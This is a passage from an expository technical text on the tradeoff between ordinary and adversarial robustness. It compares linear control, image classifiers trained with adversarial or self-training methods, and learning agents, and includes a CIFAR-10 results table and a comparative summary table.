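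The effect on ordinary error depends on how much each feature varies in the population. If the variances are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the expected squared error changes from $\lambda_1$ to $(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)/4$, so it rises if $\lambda_2$ is more than three times $\lambda_1$. With variances of 1 and 10, a correct extra example raises the error from 1 to 2.75. With enough varied data to determine every weight, the learner would find the weights 1 and 0, and the extra example would no longer raise the error.

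Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary classifier labels a large set of unlabelled images. The robust classifier then learns from both these and the images that already had labels, so its predictions have to match the ordinary classifier's over a much wider range of inputs. They prove that, in linear regression without noise, the ordinary error is never higher than the standard method's and the robust error is the lowest possible.

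On CIFAR-10, robust self-training with extra unlabelled images from the Tiny Images collection improved both ordinary and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of labelled training set. This shows that unlabelled data reduces the loss of ordinary accuracy, but not that it removes it. Yang and colleagues tested a version that used only labelled images, and its ordinary accuracy remained about nine points below that of ordinary training.

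Studies seem to disagree about the effect of more labelled data. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it once there were enough of them. In the regression that Javanmard and colleagues studied, adversarial training also helps when there are fewer examples than parameters. With ten examples per parameter, the benefit almost vanishes, and the ordinary risk soon gets worse as the adversary gets stronger.

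These results can all be true because the effect of the restriction depends on the number of examples. With very few examples, ordinary training does badly and almost any sensible restriction improves it, which may also explain why some agents improve under nominal conditions. With more examples, the restriction begins to hurt performance. With still more, this harm should fade if the altered examples keep their correct labels, but persist if the alterations change the real evidence, as they do in the regression.

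### A ceiling on the ordinary loss

Mixed H2/H-infinity design minimises average cost under a limit on the worst case. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes the mirror image for classifiers, which looks for the most robust classifier whose ordinary loss stays below a ceiling $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)\big] \le \rho$$

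If the optimisation is exact, both forms trace the same Pareto front. On the boat, an engineer can limit the squared peak gain to 3 and minimise the average cost, or limit the average cost to 1.641 and minimise the peak. Both give a gain of 0.707.

Each field limits the quantity it can check. Control engineers can certify the worst case, so it makes sense for them to limit it. Designers of image classifiers can't compute the true worst-case loss of a typical neural network, but they can estimate its ordinary loss from held-out images. If they use Robey's form, they can therefore verify the limit on ordinary loss, but have to hope that training has made the worst-case loss as small as possible.

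The algorithm penalizes loss above the ceiling and adjusts the weight of that penalty during training, much as Andam and colleagues did with their floor on an agent's reward under attack. Robey proves that, with enough data, this approach can produce a classifier whose ordinary loss exceeds the ceiling by at most a small margin. The proof assumes that the algorithm solves the training problem exactly, including finding the worst alteration of each image.

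The next table shows results that Robey and co-authors first published in 2021 for two networks on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack.

| Ceiling $\rho$ | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.0% / 1.5% | 93.8% / 16.7% |
| 0.3 | 88.7% / 31.2% | 90.1% / 24.8% |
| 0.6 | 85.6% / 49.0% | 86.1% / 52.0% |
| 0.8 | 83.8% / 50.1% | 84.3% / 50.8% |
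| 1.1 | 82.1% / 51.7% | 80.4% / 49.9% |

Robey concludes that a higher ceiling lowers ordinary accuracy and raises robust accuracy on both networks. That fits ResNet-18, but ResNet-50 loses on both measures once the ceiling passes 0.6. A higher ceiling permits every classifier that a lower one does, so raising it could never make an exact method do worse under attack. The decline must come from imperfect training or poor performance on new images. An agent trained by Belaire and colleagues behaved the same way when they gave its attacked reward too much weight.

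Adjusting the weight on the ordinary loss to meet a ceiling also gave mixed results compared with fixing it. With a fixed weight of 0.2, the method reached 86.8 percent ordinary and 49.3 percent robust accuracy, versus 86.0 and 48.4 percent for ResNet-18 with a ceiling of 0.5. None of the fixed weights reached the 51.7 percent robust accuracy of the highest ceiling. The clearest advantage of the ceiling is that the designer can set the acceptable ordinary loss in advance. However, $\rho$ limits the training loss, not the error rate, so its effect on accuracy still has to be measured.

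Robey also proposes probabilistic robustness, which requires a classifier to give the right answer for most of the permitted changes, such as 99 percent of them, instead of all. The idea comes partly from control, where engineers sometimes require a design to work with high probability. Robey shows that in some high-dimensional problems this weaker requirement does not reduce ordinary accuracy below that of the best possible classifier, while full robustness does. The weaker requirement suits random disturbances better than deliberate attacks, since an attacker will search for the remaining 1 percent.

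### Three fields compared

| | Linear control | Image classifiers | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Average cost and peak gain | Accuracy on ordinary and attacked images | Reward without and with an attack |
| Adversary | A disturbance with limited total energy | A separate small change to each image | Pushes, altered actions or false readings throughout a run |
| Source of the loss | Conflict between the objectives | Mostly limited data and imperfect training on standard datasets; conflict if changes alter the evidence | Conflict, limited models and imperfect training, often mixed together |
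| Guarantee | Exact if the model is right | Possible for individual images with special methods; otherwise only test results | Possible for single actions; bounds on total reward are usually too loose |
| Dial | Limit $\gamma$ on the peak | Weight $1/\lambda$ or ceiling $\rho$ | Adversary strength, weight or floor on attacked reward |

The biggest difference between control and the other two fields is that the control engineer has a known model. The engineer can therefore find the exact optimum, so any loss is a real property of the plant. For photographs, nobody knows the highest ordinary accuracy that is compatible with a given robust accuracy. If a robust classifier loses eight points of ordinary accuracy, some of the loss may be unavoidable and some may come from imperfect training. The regression example is an exception because its distribution is known, and its loss has the same form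 as in control.

Lee and colleagues cite this regression work among the results that motivated their own bounds for controllers, but they warn that theory from supervised learning doesn't carry over directly to control. An image classifier has no dynamics, so a mistake on one image doesn't affect the next, and the adversary can alter each image by the full allowed amount. In control, the effects of successive disturbances build up, so a disturbance that does little harm alone can be part of a very harmful sequence.

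For an agent, small losses of accuracy can add up in a similar way. Suppose a robot must make 100 correct decisions in a row and robust training raises its error rate from 1 to 2 percent. Its accuracy as a classifier falls by one percentage point, but if its errors are independent, its chance of completing the task falls from 37 to 13 percent. The person-following robot of Lechner and colleagues, for example, failed some of its scenarios after a fairly small loss of accuracy.

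Feedback can also help the agent. The boat's controller corrects an offset even if its own earlier mistake caused it, whereas a classifier labels each image only once. How much average performance an agent gives up for robustness therefore depends on whether its environment allows it to recover, which accuracy on single decisions doesn't measure.
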